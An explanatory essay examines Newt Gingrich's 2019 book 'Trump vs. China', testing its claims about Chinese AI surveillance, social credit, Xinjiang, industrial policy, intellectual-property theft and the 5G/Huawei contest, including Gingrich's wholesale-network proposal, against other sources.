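# Newt Gingrich's "Trump vs. China" (2019) on Artificial Intelligence and Technological Rivalry

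## What is the book, and what is its main argument?

*Trump vs. China: Facing America's Greatest Threat* is a book about US-China rivalry by Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and his co-author, Claire Christensen. Center Street, an imprint of the Hachette Book Group, published it on October 22, 2019. Gingrich argues that the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is working to displace the United States as the world's leading power. He treats technology as one of the main areas of competition, including artificial intelligence, mobile networks, surveillance systems, and space. He also blames Americans for much of their own trouble.

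Gingrich, a Republican and former history professor, represented a Georgia district in the House for twenty years and ran for president in 2012, as del Guidice (2019) notes in *China Its Own Biggest Problem, Newt Gingrich Says*. He was Speaker from 1995 to 1999. He held no post in Donald Trump's administration, but he had already written two admiring books about Trump, and *Good sense from Gingrich on China* (2019), a friendly review in Asia Times, places him in the president's inner circle. Christensen has a bachelor's degree in government and directs research and Chinese studies at Gingrich's production and consulting company, Gingrich 360, according to her staff biography there, *Claire Christensen*.

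Neither author came to the subject as an engineer or a China scholar, and they rely heavily on other people's work. The first edition of Gingrich's *Trump vs. China* (2019) has 407 pages, 24 of them references. They also did some first-hand research. Del Guidice reports that, at a launch event two days after publication, Gingrich said he had asked a senior Chinese leader about the camps in western China that hold more than a million people, and was told to think of them as "boarding schools."

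The title has changed more than once. Gingrich called the unfinished book *Trump vs. China: America's Greatest Challenge* in his May 2019 article *China and how we got it wrong*. By October, "Challenge" had become "Threat." Hachette now sells the e-book as *America's Greatest Challenge: Confronting the Chinese Communist Party*, but still lists it under the original 2019 date. The likeliest date for this change is June 8, 2021, when the paperback went on sale under the new title, less than five months after Trump left office. The sales copy still uses the title "Trump vs. China."

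### The setting in 2019

Trump began putting tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, citing forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft, and China responded with its own tariffs. By mid-May 2019, Trump had kept raising US tariffs and his government had also filed criminal charges against Huawei, according to Fortune (2019).

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei led the world in mobile network equipment, meaning the antennas, base stations and switches that phone companies buy. Phone companies were then starting to install 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which carries more data with less delay than 4G and can connect far more devices at once. If factories and vehicles come to depend on 5G, its suppliers will matter much more than they did when mobile networks carried phone calls. The Daily Signal's *Winning the Tech Battle With China* describes two American worries about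 Huawei, that it could use its access to spy or could shut down communications in a cyberwar.

The US government had restricted Huawei's business since 2018. In May 2019 it put the company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms needed a license to sell it parts or software. American officials were also pressing allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, an effort that the journalist David Sanger (2020) treated as a critical test for the United States.

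The quarrel over one company had its roots in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the Chinese government announced in 2015. China aimed to lead ten advanced manufacturing sectors, including robotics, aircraft and electric cars, and to rely less on foreigners in them. Gingrich's alarm about this sort of ambition was shared well beyond Trump's supporters. An essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center described a sharp response from both American parties once Xi Jinping, China's leader, moved to challenge US primacy in technology.

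### What is in it

The catalog record at NOBLE, a Massachusetts library network, lists seventeen chapters in three parts. The first part, named after the book, has eight chapters. It opens with "America's Greatest Challenge" and "The Real Modern China," and also includes "Crushing Dissent," "The Art of Persuasion," "Gathering Sand" and three chapters on technology. The second part, "Understanding China," consists of "The Return of the Middle Kingdom," "Ally, Enemy, Strategic Partner" and "Sobered Realism." The third, "Global Challenges," begins with "Stealing the Sea" and "Belt and Road to Everywhere." A chapter on space follows, then "War Fighting vs. War Posturing" and "Not China's Fault," which covers American failings. The last chapter, which some libraries list separately as a conclusion, is "Where We Are and What We Must Do."

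The chapters most relevant to technology are "Trade and Theft," "Big Data, AI, and E-Tyranny" ("e-tyranny" is Gingrich's word for political control by digital means), "The 5G Challenge," and "The New High Ground," on space. The book contains little about the trade war its title suggests. The Asia Times reviewer counted two dutiful paragraphs praising Trump's tariffs and thirty pages on American inaction over 5G.

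### The argument

Gingrich starts from a contrast between two political traditions. Asia Times quotes a passage in which he contrasts a Western tradition of "freedom under law," at least 3,000 years old and rooted in Athens, Rome and Jerusalem, with a Chinese tradition of "order imposed by a centralized system," which he traces back at least 3,500 years. He does not think the two can coexist. In *America's way of life is threatened by an adversary seeking world domination*, published the week the book was released, Gingrich quotes the book's claim that Trump's program and Xi's "China Dream" are incompatible, and that one of them "will ultimately define the future of the human race."

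In the same article, Gingrich insists that he opposes a system. He writes that there is no evidence that the Chinese people as a whole want to dominate the world, and that the conflict is not between cultures or ethnicities.

That is hard to reconcile with the 3,500 years of history. If centralized order is such an old habit, the party, founded in 1921, only continues it, and China might not look very different without the party. If the party is the problem, the ancient history is mostly irrelevant. Taiwan, which has a largely Chinese cultural inheritance and has been a democracy since the 1990s, fits the second explanation much better. The publisher's copywriters also seem to have wavered between the two. One blurb for Gingrich's *Trump vs. China* warns of "China's reemergence as a world power" and never mentions the party. It must predate the finished book, because it promises what his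 research "will show." The later blurb is all about a party dictatorship.

Gingrich thinks the Chinese Communist Party directs the country's ministries, companies and generals together, which makes the rivalry between systems more alarming than it would be if they often got in each other's way. He calls this an "all-of-society and all-of-government effort" (again as quoted by Asia Times), which includes company engineers and university laboratories as well as the army.

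Gingrich's "all-of-society" claim is easiest to support for the army. In a 2019 Fox News article on 5G, he correctly pointed out that the People's Liberation Army is an extension of the party first and of the state second. The claim is harder to support for companies. A text published by the USC US-China Institute argues that Huawei and similar firms are not genuinely private, but it claims only that they can act as arms of the state "in some important respects or for some purposes." The party's ability to commandeer a company is reason enough for a government to think twice about buying that company's network equipment. But it does not show that Chinese companies ordinarily act together under one plan, which is what "all-of-society" implies.

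Gingrich draws a general rule for judging Chinese technology from the fact of Party control. The Federalist's *Newt Gingrich's Essential Primer On The Challenges Of Communist China*, another favorable review, summarizes the rule in its own words as a prudent assumption that the regime's efforts are "dual-use." In export control, the term covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a precision machine tool, and officials usually assess them item by item. The assumption here is much broader. It covers political as well as military uses, and it applies to whole policies, including the Belt and Road Initiative (China's program of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad), and even to economic growth. It also means that a Chinese project has to be shown harmless before anyone treats it as harmless.

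This rule makes some sense when outsiders cannot inspect what the party asks of a company, and when a network, once built, stays in place for many years. But almost any advanced technology, including American technology, has a military use, so the rule gives little help in deciding which products to restrict. It is also unclear what evidence could count against the rule.

China's official policy of joining civilian and military work is called military-civil fusion, and how far the state really does this is also a question of fact. Tai Ming Cheung's *Innovate to Dominate* studied the policy through hundreds of documents, with funding from the US Defense Department. *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, The China Project's review of the book, says a large part of it is about this fusion, "or a lack thereof." Chinese leaders plainly want fusion, but a presumption of dual use tends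 to blur the difference between wanting it and having it.

Finally, Gingrich argues that the party wants global dominance, with China restored as the "Middle Kingdom" at the center of human affairs. The best documentary evidence he offers in his articles is a 2013 speech by Xi, parts of which came out in the spring of 2019. Writing for Fox News, he interpreted it as a call to a life-and-death struggle with the West. In the lines he quotes, Xi says that capitalism must die out and socialism must win, but he also tells party members to prepare for "long-term cooperation and struggle between the two social systems" and to reckon with a long period of Western superiority in science and arms. The speech is therefore good evidence that Xi sees a contest between systems, but weaker evidence of a plan for global dominance.

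Even Gingrich's admirers differ on China's aims. The reviewer for The Federalist takes from the book that the party puts its own power, privilege and survival above everything else. That priority would give the party reasons to avoid some of the risks that a bid for dominance requires. The reviewer for Asia Times thinks China has never much cared how other countries govern themselves.

### Go and chess

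Gingrich compares two board games to explain how separate Chinese policies could add up to a single campaign. The comparison appears in the book, according to The Federalist, but he had already set it out at length in a Fox News article in the spring of 2019. That article credits David Lai of the US Army War College and Henry Kissinger's *On China*.

In chess, the pieces have unequal powers, and a player wins by checkmating the king. Players guard their strongest pieces and look for a decisive attack. Go, or *wei qi* in Chinese, begins with an empty 19-by-19 grid. One player has 181 black stones and the other has 180 white ones, all of equal value. They take turns placing a stone on an intersection and gain territory by surrounding empty points or enemy stones. Whoever holds more territory at the end wins. Several fights go on at once across the board, and a good player knows when to give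 one up.

"Trump vs. China" compares American strategy to chess and Chinese strategy to Go. Gingrich lists some of the moves China has already made, including artificially cheap Huawei equipment, loans to Belt and Road countries, new islands in the South China Sea, and forced technology transfers. Someone looking for a direct attack might dismiss each of these on its own, but Gingrich wants Americans to consider them together.

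The idea is older than Kissinger's book. The American Conservative recommends Scott Boorman's *The Protracted Game*, which read Mao's revolution through Go in 1969. Go players are less impressed. A text in the archive of the American Go Association calls it an "old and flawed thesis" spread by people with only a rudimentary grasp of the game, and adds that the same theory once cast the Vietnamese communists as Go strategists, although Go was never part of Vietnamese culture. That is a damaging example. If the theory fits people who did not play, then what it describes is any patient opponent working on several fronts, and the game explains nothing about China in particular. (Patience itself needs no board game. Linda Lim, an emeritus professor of corporate strategy at Michigan, told Fortune that China simply had no incentive to play a short game over trade.)

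The comparison with Go has an odder problem. Gingrich explains that total defeat is rare in an even game and that players usually win by a few points. Both sides finish with territory, which is hard to reconcile with a contest between two systems in which only one will define the human future. It fits better with what he said on his book tour at the University of Southern California. Daily Trojan's *Newt Gingrich speaks on China, politics at Bovard* reports that he gave two possible endings, in which Americans either do what the Chinese want or become strong enough that the Chinese avoid fighting or pressuring them. The second and better ending is deterrence, which leaves China in place as a rival.

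### How Gingrich changed his mind

In his May 2019 article, Gingrich counts himself among those who sold Americans a "fantasy version of China" and says he once believed that open markets and shared information would bring the country out of its totalitarian past. According to the Washington Times (2024), "We were wrong" was a main theme of the book's marketing, which presented conservative support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization as the chief mistake.

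He went into more detail in 2021 at COSM, a technology conference, in a talk that Mind Matters' *Gingrich at COSM* reports. The man he had misread was Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after Mao. Gingrich had taken the reforms for the beginning of a road to democracy and now felt "really pretty stupid." Deng, he said, was an old party man who had strongly favored crushing the students at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Deng's real reasoning about markets was that "life has to be good enough that people will tolerate us." (He also called Deng a founding member of the party. Deng joined in France a few years after it began.)

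On this reading, the party opened markets to stay in power, so trade strengthens it and waiting for it to liberalize is a losing strategy. In the book, as quoted by Asia Times, Gingrich allows that China may give up dictatorship "at some point in the distant future," but he sees a grave danger that it will overwhelm the West long before then. By 2019 China had grown much richer without becoming freer, which is strong evidence against the earlier hope that trade would liberalize it, but weaker evidence about what the party wants abroad. A reader could accept everything Gingrich says about Deng and still doubt that the party is seeking dominance.

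The technology writer George Gilder, who debated Gingrich at COSM, had broader doubts. Gingrich thought there was at least an even chance that America would lose to China within thirty to fifty years. Gilder thought treating China as the leading threat was self-defeating and wanted more trade with it. He called Xi a "control freak" but, unlike Gingrich, saw this as a weakness. Mind Matters reports that he argued a ruler who extinguishes freedom cannot beat an entrepreneurial economy.

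## What does it say about AI, surveillance and state-led industry?

Gilder's view of Xi is not reassuring if political control and technical progress go together, as Gingrich describes in "Big Data, AI, and E-Tyranny" and "Trade and Theft." In his account, the party uses new technology to control people and uses its power over companies to get more technology.

### From data to control

The argument in Gingrich's book starts with data collection. Goodreads reviewers say it warns about TikTok, drones from the Chinese company DJI, and Western cars built in China with tracking devices inside.

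Data matter because AI systems learn from them. A facial-recognition program learns from huge numbers of photographs, then compares a face on camera with the pictures in a database. More photographs generally mean fewer mistakes. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* connects this to an old Western hope that a country would need democratic institutions to become a technological leader. AI puts that hope in doubt because a government that doesn't need people's consent can collect a great deal of data.

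Police can then pick a wanted person out of a crowd, and officials can reward or penalize people based on what they know about them. In a Fox News article that autumn, Gingrich called the result an "ultra-high-tech police state."

The last step is export, and *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) gives examples from companies other than Huawei. In early 2018, a Malaysian auxiliary police force arranged for the Chinese company Yitu to supply facial recognition so its officers could check body-camera images against a central database. That April, another Chinese company, CloudWalk, reportedly agreed to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe's security services and build a national image database. Feldstein considers such sales a key part of Chinese strategy. But he also mentions Singapore's plan to put facial recognition on every public lamppost, which suggests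 that many governments want these systems regardless of who sells them.

Many others shared Gingrich's concern about AI surveillance in 2019. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2019), said at the opening of a hearing in May that Beijing was using AI to "optimize and cement the social control of its population." Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues (2019) shared this concern in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, but added that the new surveillance tools still needed a great deal of human work, including preparing the data.

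In all of this, AI is an instrument of the state. One Goodreads reviewer lists it with quantum computing and cyber capabilities as part of China's military build-up, and another mentions it in connection with facial recognition and the camps in Xinjiang. Neither the reviewers nor Gingrich's articles from that autumn mention dangers from AI itself, such as its makers losing control of it. The chapter may still discuss such dangers, but they were evidently not a large part of his case. His emphasis is similar in Gingrich 360's later *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race*, where he compares AI to electrification and the internet and names falling behind as the danger.

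### Social credit

Gingrich's description of China's social credit system is much less accurate than his general picture of surveillance. In the Fox News article, he wrote that Chinese people are "constantly monitored and scored" on their lifestyles, party loyalty, and public and private statements. He said that low scorers lose access to public transportation, the internet and good schools, and that some people with very low scores "may simply disappear."

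China has no single score for every citizen. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 local systems that score individuals. One covers the province of Hainan, and the other 55 are in cities, of which China has nearly 700 at the prefecture and county levels. Hangzhou's system had more than five million registered users, but some of the others had no clear scoring method. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, counts 19 cities, probably because it includes only systems that combine rewards with punishments.

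Experts made the same mistake in 2019. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher, wrote in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that officials were working on a nationwide system to assess "the conduct of every Chinese citizen." Chinese officials had encouraged this reading. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a system "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step."

Something close to Gingrich's description did exist in at least one city. SCCEI summarizes research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a city of one million people, which they give the pseudonym "Meritown". Its 2019 system starts every adult with 1,000 points and has 389 rules for adding or subtracting points. The best-rated residents get discounts on heating, while police monitor the worst-rated. A quarter of the 71 most severe offenses are political, and two-thirds of those involve petitioning the local government,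 which is legal. A resident who loses 50 points for abusing a family member can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Much of the everyday information comes from village and neighborhood committee staff, who report such things as how people dispose of their trash, so this part of the system is closer to an old-fashioned network of informers than to AI.

The travel bans are real, but they come from blacklists, not low scores. The main blacklist is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to obey a court order, such as an order to pay a debt. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* reports that about nine million people were on it in 2024. They cannot buy airline or high-speed rail tickets, according to the state-run China Daily, but they can still take ordinary trains and buses. China Daily reported in January 2026 that the list had shrunk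 for two years in a row. The penalties can still be far out of proportion. The China Story describes companies blacklisted over unpaid fines of 500 yuan (about $70), whose executives could then no longer fly.

There is less evidence for the other penalties. AIplusInfo's *China's Social Credit System*, not a strong source, reports that authorities barred 17 people from further schooling after they refused military service in 2017, and that a university turned away a student in 2018 because of his father's unpaid loan. It mentions slower internet only as a prediction by the writer Rachel Botsman. Disappearances do happen in China, but through secret police detention, which requires no score. Michael Caster, one of the two guests on the podcast episode Gingrich was promoting in the article, had edited a book about these detentions.

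Beijing had already begun to limit the scoring by the time Gingrich wrote. In July 2019 the state planning agency ordered that local points could bring rewards but not penalties, and at the end of 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to severe violations. Rongcheng, the best-known site of compulsory scoring, made its scheme voluntary, and German journalists who went there in 2024 found that nobody cared about points any more. Some local officials did not comply immediately. During the pandemic, Meritown took ten points from people who went without a mask.

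The China Story also describes government bodies that still fail to share their records with each other. In 2017 the central bank refused a credit license to Sesame Credit, a private score based partly on people's shopping at Alibaba. Gingrich's account makes turning data into control look much easier than this. Chen and Grossklags see somewhat more automation, including live scores in the city of Xiamen, but caution that they relied on public documents and may have missed unpublished rules.

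Since then the system has grown mainly as a way to regulate companies. Officials in Zhejiang province sorted about 2.65 million businesses by risk and used the results to guide 220,787 inspections. According to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, central guidelines from March 2025 allow authorities to cut seriously dishonest businesses off from government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings. In March 2026 the State Council issued its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports that another blacklist, for finance, is due to start in October 2026. The China Story's 2024 suggestion that the whole system might be dying now looks wrong for companies. However, NPC Observer's *Social Credit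 System Development Law* still listed the national law as not enacted in January 2026.

Police surveillance is probably the first concern for anyone worried about e-tyranny. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* concluded that security platforms were more invasive than social credit and had advanced "with significantly fewer limitations."

### Xinjiang

Gingrich's claims about Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, are better supported. According to a Goodreads reviewer who was alarmed enough to check the footnotes, the book reports that face-recognition cameras cover all public spaces, every phone must carry an app that tracks its owner's location and messages, and people gain or lose points for their behavior. In its account, those with low scores lose public services and eventually "volunteer" for a camp.

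Investigators have documented much of this. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that Xinjiang police used with a regional database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The database combined information from checkpoints, cameras and home visits. The app prompted officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity or driving a car registered to someone else. In November 2019, a month after the book came out, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked party documents. According to one, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training," the official name for the camps. Feldstein identifies CloudWalk as a supplier of facial recognition to Xinjiang's police.

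In 2017 the Wall Street Journal described a form from a neighborhood in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, on which people lost points for being Uyghur and for praying daily. So officials did score people in at least part of Xinjiang, but as a local security measure separate from social credit.

AI's contribution is easy to overstate. Many of the app's triggers were simple rules, and officers had to visit homes and type in the answers, which fits the limit that Ahmed and colleagues described. Party leaders decided on mass detention, and the software helped them quickly choose whom to detain.

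Gilder told the COSM audience that accusations of genocide in Xinjiang were baseless. Lawyers disagree about whether the term applies, but there is evidence of mass detention either way. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity.

### Made in China 2025

According to one Goodreads reviewer, Gingrich also describes a China that steals intellectual property, forces foreign companies to transfer technology, and uses predatory pricing to drive competitors out of the market. The reviewer quotes the book's claim that "virtually every Chinese company will support every other Chinese company." China's carmakers do not fit that claim well, since they fought a price war so fierce that the government stepped in to calm it in 2025.

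In *The China threat is real*, published the same day as the book, Gingrich (2019) described Made in China 2025 as a plan for at least 70 percent Chinese content in certain products by 2025. This roughly matches a Hoover Institution analysis, which gives the target as 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and key materials across ten sectors, with a dominant position in world markets by 2049. The book's appendix is less accurate. It reprints Vice President Mike Pence's October 2018 speech on China at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In the transcript hosted by the USC US-China Institute, Pence says the party aims to control "90 percent of the world's most advanced industries." The 70 percent target was much less ambitious because it concerned China's own supply.

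Robots are a good test of how well the planning worked. According to Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a related plan for 2016 to 2020 called for 150,000 industrial robots a year. China made 237,000 in 2020, and in 2021 it made 363,000, more than twice the target. By 2023 it was deploying more robots than the rest of the world combined.

The result is less impressive as a measure of self-sufficiency, because China's output includes robots from foreign-owned factories. Tobin reports that Chinese companies met somewhat more than half of domestic demand in early 2024, so even this sector was still short of the 70 percent standard. Missing a forecast by so much is also weak evidence of good planning. China's working-age population has fallen by 14 million since 2016, and manufacturers short of workers would have bought many robots even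 without a target.

Other sectors have done well too. Hoover cites the Rhodium Group's finding that Chinese companies took market share from foreign ones in every sector of the plan. It also cites a Bloomberg assessment that China leads the world in five technologies: high-speed rail, graphene, drones, solar panels, and electric vehicles with their lithium batteries. In seven others, China was still behind but closing the gap. Chinese companies now make about two-thirds of the electric cars sold worldwide.

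The worst shortfall is in computer chips. IC Insights, a market research company, estimated in 2022 that chips made in China met 16.7 percent of the country's demand in 2021 and would meet only about 21 percent by 2026. Foreign-owned plants made more than half of those chips in 2021. Recent government orders also suggest a missed target. According to Hoover, Beijing has banned major technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, told carmakers to avoid foreign chips if at all possible, and given city-owned companies until 2027 to switch to Chinese chips. China also falls short in airliners. Its C919 entered service in 2023 with engines from a US-French joint venture.

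The government's methods help explain this mixed record. Sichuan province refused insurance payments to hospitals unless they used Chinese medical devices in fifteen categories. Such pressure works when a decent domestic product exists or nearly exists, but it does much less for advanced chips, because Chinese companies cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment and have not yet learned to build it. Tobin, who shares much of Gingrich's alarm, puts China's industrial policy spending at $248 billion in 2022 and concedes that not all of its initiatives succeed.

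### How much did China steal?

In an article published on the book's release day, Gingrich wrote that China would "probably" reach its goals by stealing the intellectual property in imported technology and making its own versions. At COSM in 2021, he put the amount stolen at $700 billion. Mind Matters reports that Gilder called this a "nonsense figure" and said that every large technology company accuses its rivals of stealing, especially the more creative ones.

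Five years earlier, Gingrich had put the figure at $360 billion a year. Jacobson (2016), in *Newt Gingrich says China stole $360 billion in intellectual property from U.S*, traced it to William Evanina, a senior US counterintelligence official. Using reports from nearly 140 companies, Evanina had said that hacking cost the US economy $400 billion a year and that the Chinese government was probably behind 90 percent of the attacks. Taking 90 percent of $400 billion gives $360 billion, but this calculation assumes that Chinese attacks did as much damage, on average, as other attacks, and it leaves out theft that involves no hacking.

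Other estimates differ in which countries and losses they count. The private Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property estimated in 2013 that the United States lost about $300 billion a year to intellectual property theft by all countries, and blamed China for 50 to 80 percent of it, or $150 billion to $240 billion. Its 2017 update estimated $225 billion to $600 billion, again for all countries, and counted counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. Republican congressman Michael McCaul's *The US Must Counter China's Malign Agenda* attributes "up to $600 billion" a year to China alone.

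No version of the number is reliable. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute asked Jacobson whether to count what a secret is worth to its owner or to the thief. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that if a thief steals something worth $100 and cannot use it, the actual loss is zero. Mind Matters does not give a period for Gingrich's $700 billion. As a yearly figure, it is higher than any of these estimates, but as a total over several years, it is lower than most of them would imply. So Gilder was right to distrust the figure. He was less convincing about the theft itself, since Justin Hughes, a law professor who called all such estimates "guesstimates," still spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars.

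Theft also explains less about China's position than Gingrich thought. According to Hoover, China overtook the United States in international patent filings in 2019, the year the book came out, and Huawei filed more than any other company. In 2016, a Chinese company bought Germany's Kuka, one of the best foreign robot makers.

### Where China stands in AI

China published its main AI plan in July 2017. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that this was less than two months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. The goal was for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Scola and Savage (2019) report in *'We are being outspent. We are being outpaced'*. Before that, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and be ahead in some areas by 2025.

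The 2025 goal was vague, and China can fairly claim to have met it. China was already strong in facial recognition, and early that year the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that came close to the best American ones. Tobin notes that DeepSeek trained the model on American chips, including some that US export rules did not restrict until October 2023.

American companies still have the strongest public models in late 2026. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they lead among models that anyone can download and run. That gap is small with four years left until 2030, although the shortage of advanced chips will make it harder to close.

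## What does it say about 5G and Huawei, and was its remedy sound?

China was still trying to catch up with the United States in AI, but it already had the leading supplier in mobile networks. The seventh chapter of Gingrich's book, "The 5G Challenge," treats this as an emergency. Gingrich also called China's lead in 5G the "biggest strategic disaster in U.S. history," according to FPRI's *China's 5G Challenge to the US Is for the Future* (2020).

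### The case against Huawei

As Asia Times presents it, much of the chapter's case consists of quotations from other people. Those he quotes say that Huawei is winning because it offers "far better prices," better service and more advanced equipment, that China has outspent the United States on wireless infrastructure by $8 to $10 billion since 2015, and that the race is as important as the Manhattan Project or the moon landing. Gingrich also thinks that whoever builds the network will shape what runs on it. If American companies lead the construction, he writes, "then American companies will be the ones developing the future technologies" that use it.

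The spending figure apparently comes from *5G*, a 2018 paper by the consulting firm Deloitte. It put the gap at $8 to $10 billion a year, after adjusting for China's larger population, and at about $24 billion in total since 2015. The book omits "per year", so it understates the gap and weakens Gingrich's own case. The difference in construction was even larger. Since 2015 China had added more than 350,000 wireless sites, and the United States fewer than 30,000. One reason was that permits and civil engineering cost five to seven times as much in the United States.

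The claim about who shapes what runs on the network is weaker. In the 4G years, Ericsson and Nokia sold base stations to much of the world and no American company was a major maker of them, yet American phone software and apps dominated outside China. Deloitte credits American carriers' quick installation of 4G, which gave American developers somewhere to try out streaming and mobile apps. Sanger and Brooks (2020) point out in *Battlefield 5G* that American companies did have a hold on other parts of the system, including Cisco's switches and Qualcomm's radio technology. But TikTok later became one of the most popular apps in the United States, where the big carriers use hardly any Huawei equipment.

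Gingrich's argument about security is stronger. A company that supplies a network also supplies its software updates, and American officials argued that Chinese law requires Huawei to help the intelligence services if they ask. Sanger and Brooks report that these officials had no conclusive evidence and that European governments considered the danger speculative. But if proof emerged after a network was built, the network would be hard to replace.

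Gingrich also raises a military worry. In a passage that The Federalist quotes, he writes that Huawei and China are "astoundingly quick to offer surveillance systems" in countries with major American bases, and he asks how American troops can operate there safely. Such systems are mainly cameras and the software that searches their images. Encryption can protect what a soldier sends over a phone network, but it can't hide a convoy from a street camera. This is a good reason to worry about Huawei's cameras, but it has little to do with 5G, because a country can keep Huawei out of its phone network and still buy its surveillance systems.

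### The wholesale network

Gingrich set out his remedy in Newsweek in February 2019. He wanted a "carrier-neutral, wholesale-only, nationwide 5G network," built with private money in two to three years.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, normally auctions licenses to spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones use. Winners such as Verizon build their own networks and sell service to the public. Under the wholesale plan, the Pentagon, which controlled a lot of useful spectrum, would invite private companies to build a shared network on it. The government would still own the spectrum and would charge for its use. The operator would sell capacity to anyone who wanted it but would have no retail customers. Forbes' *America's 5G Rendezvous With Destiny* lists phone companies, electric utilities, FedEx and GM as likely buyers. The military would have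 priority, and Rivada Networks (2020), a small company that hoped to run such a network, told the Pentagon that military users could displace commercial ones when they needed the capacity.

It is less clear whether the book itself adopts the plan. The Federalist's reviewer mentions only "recommendations for how to compete in telecommunications while ensuring security," and the Asia Times reviewer doesn't describe the remedy. Gingrich was still interested in May 2019, when he sent the FCC a report that asked the Pentagon to call for proposals on sharing its spectrum, according to American Oversight's *Inside Newt Gingrich’s 5G Pitch to the FCC* (2021). The book came out five months later, so it probably recommends something similar.

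The big American carriers already avoided Huawei, so it was not obvious how a new American network would hurt the company. Declan Ganley, Rivada's chief executive, argued that cheaper spectrum would leave operators with more money for equipment. For security reasons, they would spend it on costlier gear from Nokia, Ericsson or Samsung, as Asia Times reported in February 2019. Gingrich put more weight on price, writing for Fox News that only a wholesale approach could bring prices down far enough to undercut Huawei's subsidized deals.

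An example with invented numbers shows how Ganley's argument works. A phone company has $1 billion for a new network, and spectrum costs $400 million at auction. Huawei's equipment costs $500 million and Nokia's costs $700 million. Choosing Nokia would bring the total to $1.1 billion, which is over budget, so the company buys from Huawei and spends $900 million. Now suppose a new pricing system cuts the cost of spectrum to $250 million. The total with Nokia falls to $950 million, which the company can afford.

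But the Huawei network now costs $750 million, so it is still $200 million cheaper. Cheaper spectrum can therefore sway only companies that already have another reason to avoid Huawei, such as security worries or pressure from their government. A company that cares only about cost will still buy from Huawei, and Chinese state banks can always increase the discount.

The savings would also have to reach countries where Huawei was competing for contracts. On this point, the Forbes article predicts a shock to investors. Banks helping to finance Huawei's foreign projects expected prices to fall slowly, and a cheap American network would make them reconsider. But the article concedes that the plan would probably not stop Huawei completely. It suggests that the plan might delay the company by six months or more, which is a small benefit from reorganizing the American wireless industry.

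### The objections

Doug Brake, who directed spectrum policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Asia Times that the competition to make network equipment "is a very different issue from the spectrum policy." Ganley replied with the argument about savings, and the example shows that argument's limits. But Brake made the two issues sound more separate than they are, because manufacturers build equipment for particular frequencies.

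Gingrich's argument about frequencies was better than his argument about price. American carriers were starting 5G on very high frequencies, which carry a lot of data but only for a few hundred yards. Bloomberg's *Gingrich Opens Rift With Trump on 5G* reported that an analyst who tried Verizon's service in Chicago found it reached about 200 feet. Most other countries had chosen lower frequencies, which travel farther. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, warned that the United States might find itself "without a global supply base" if it used different frequencies from other countries. Gingrich was right that the country needed lower frequencies and that the Pentagon held many of them, but this didn't show that a wholesaler should run them.

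James Lewis, who had also questioned the estimates of Chinese theft, thought the real problem was too little public money. He blamed "the unwillingness of Republicans to pay taxes" for a lack of infrastructure and basic research, and added that "the Reverend Gingrich had a hand in this." Gingrich wanted to rely on private capital instead. But American companies already had plenty of capital and stayed out of radio equipment because it wasn't lucrative, which cheaper spectrum would not have changed.

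Public money hasn't solved the problem so far either. In 2022 Congress set aside $1.5 billion to encourage networks that mix parts from different makers, so that newcomers could sell one part without supplying a whole network. An analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group still thinks such mixed networks are unlikely to play a major role, according to Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*.

James Baker, a former FBI general counsel who had also worked at Verizon, raised the most practical objection. In *5G Networks Must Be Secure and Reliable*, Baker (2019) called it "simply unrealistic" to expect newcomers to deliver a secure national network in two to three years. Big networks need many skilled technicians just to keep running, and any builder, wholesale or not, would need permits from many state and local governments. Rivada had a former chief financial officer of Sprint on its board. But in 2017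 it had lost a contract for a national emergency workers' network to AT&T, and a federal judge agreed with officials that Rivada appeared to lack the financial capacity. Rivada's spokesman replied that the officials had ignored its partners.

Mexico had already tried a wholesale network, and its experience supports Baker. Hazlett and Wallsten (2018) reported that political delays and red tape had crippled the project. Altán Redes, the company building the network, hoped to reach 30 percent of the population through a resale deal with Telcel, the dominant carrier it was supposed to challenge. Altán sought bankruptcy protection in 2021, and the Mexican government took a majority stake the next year.

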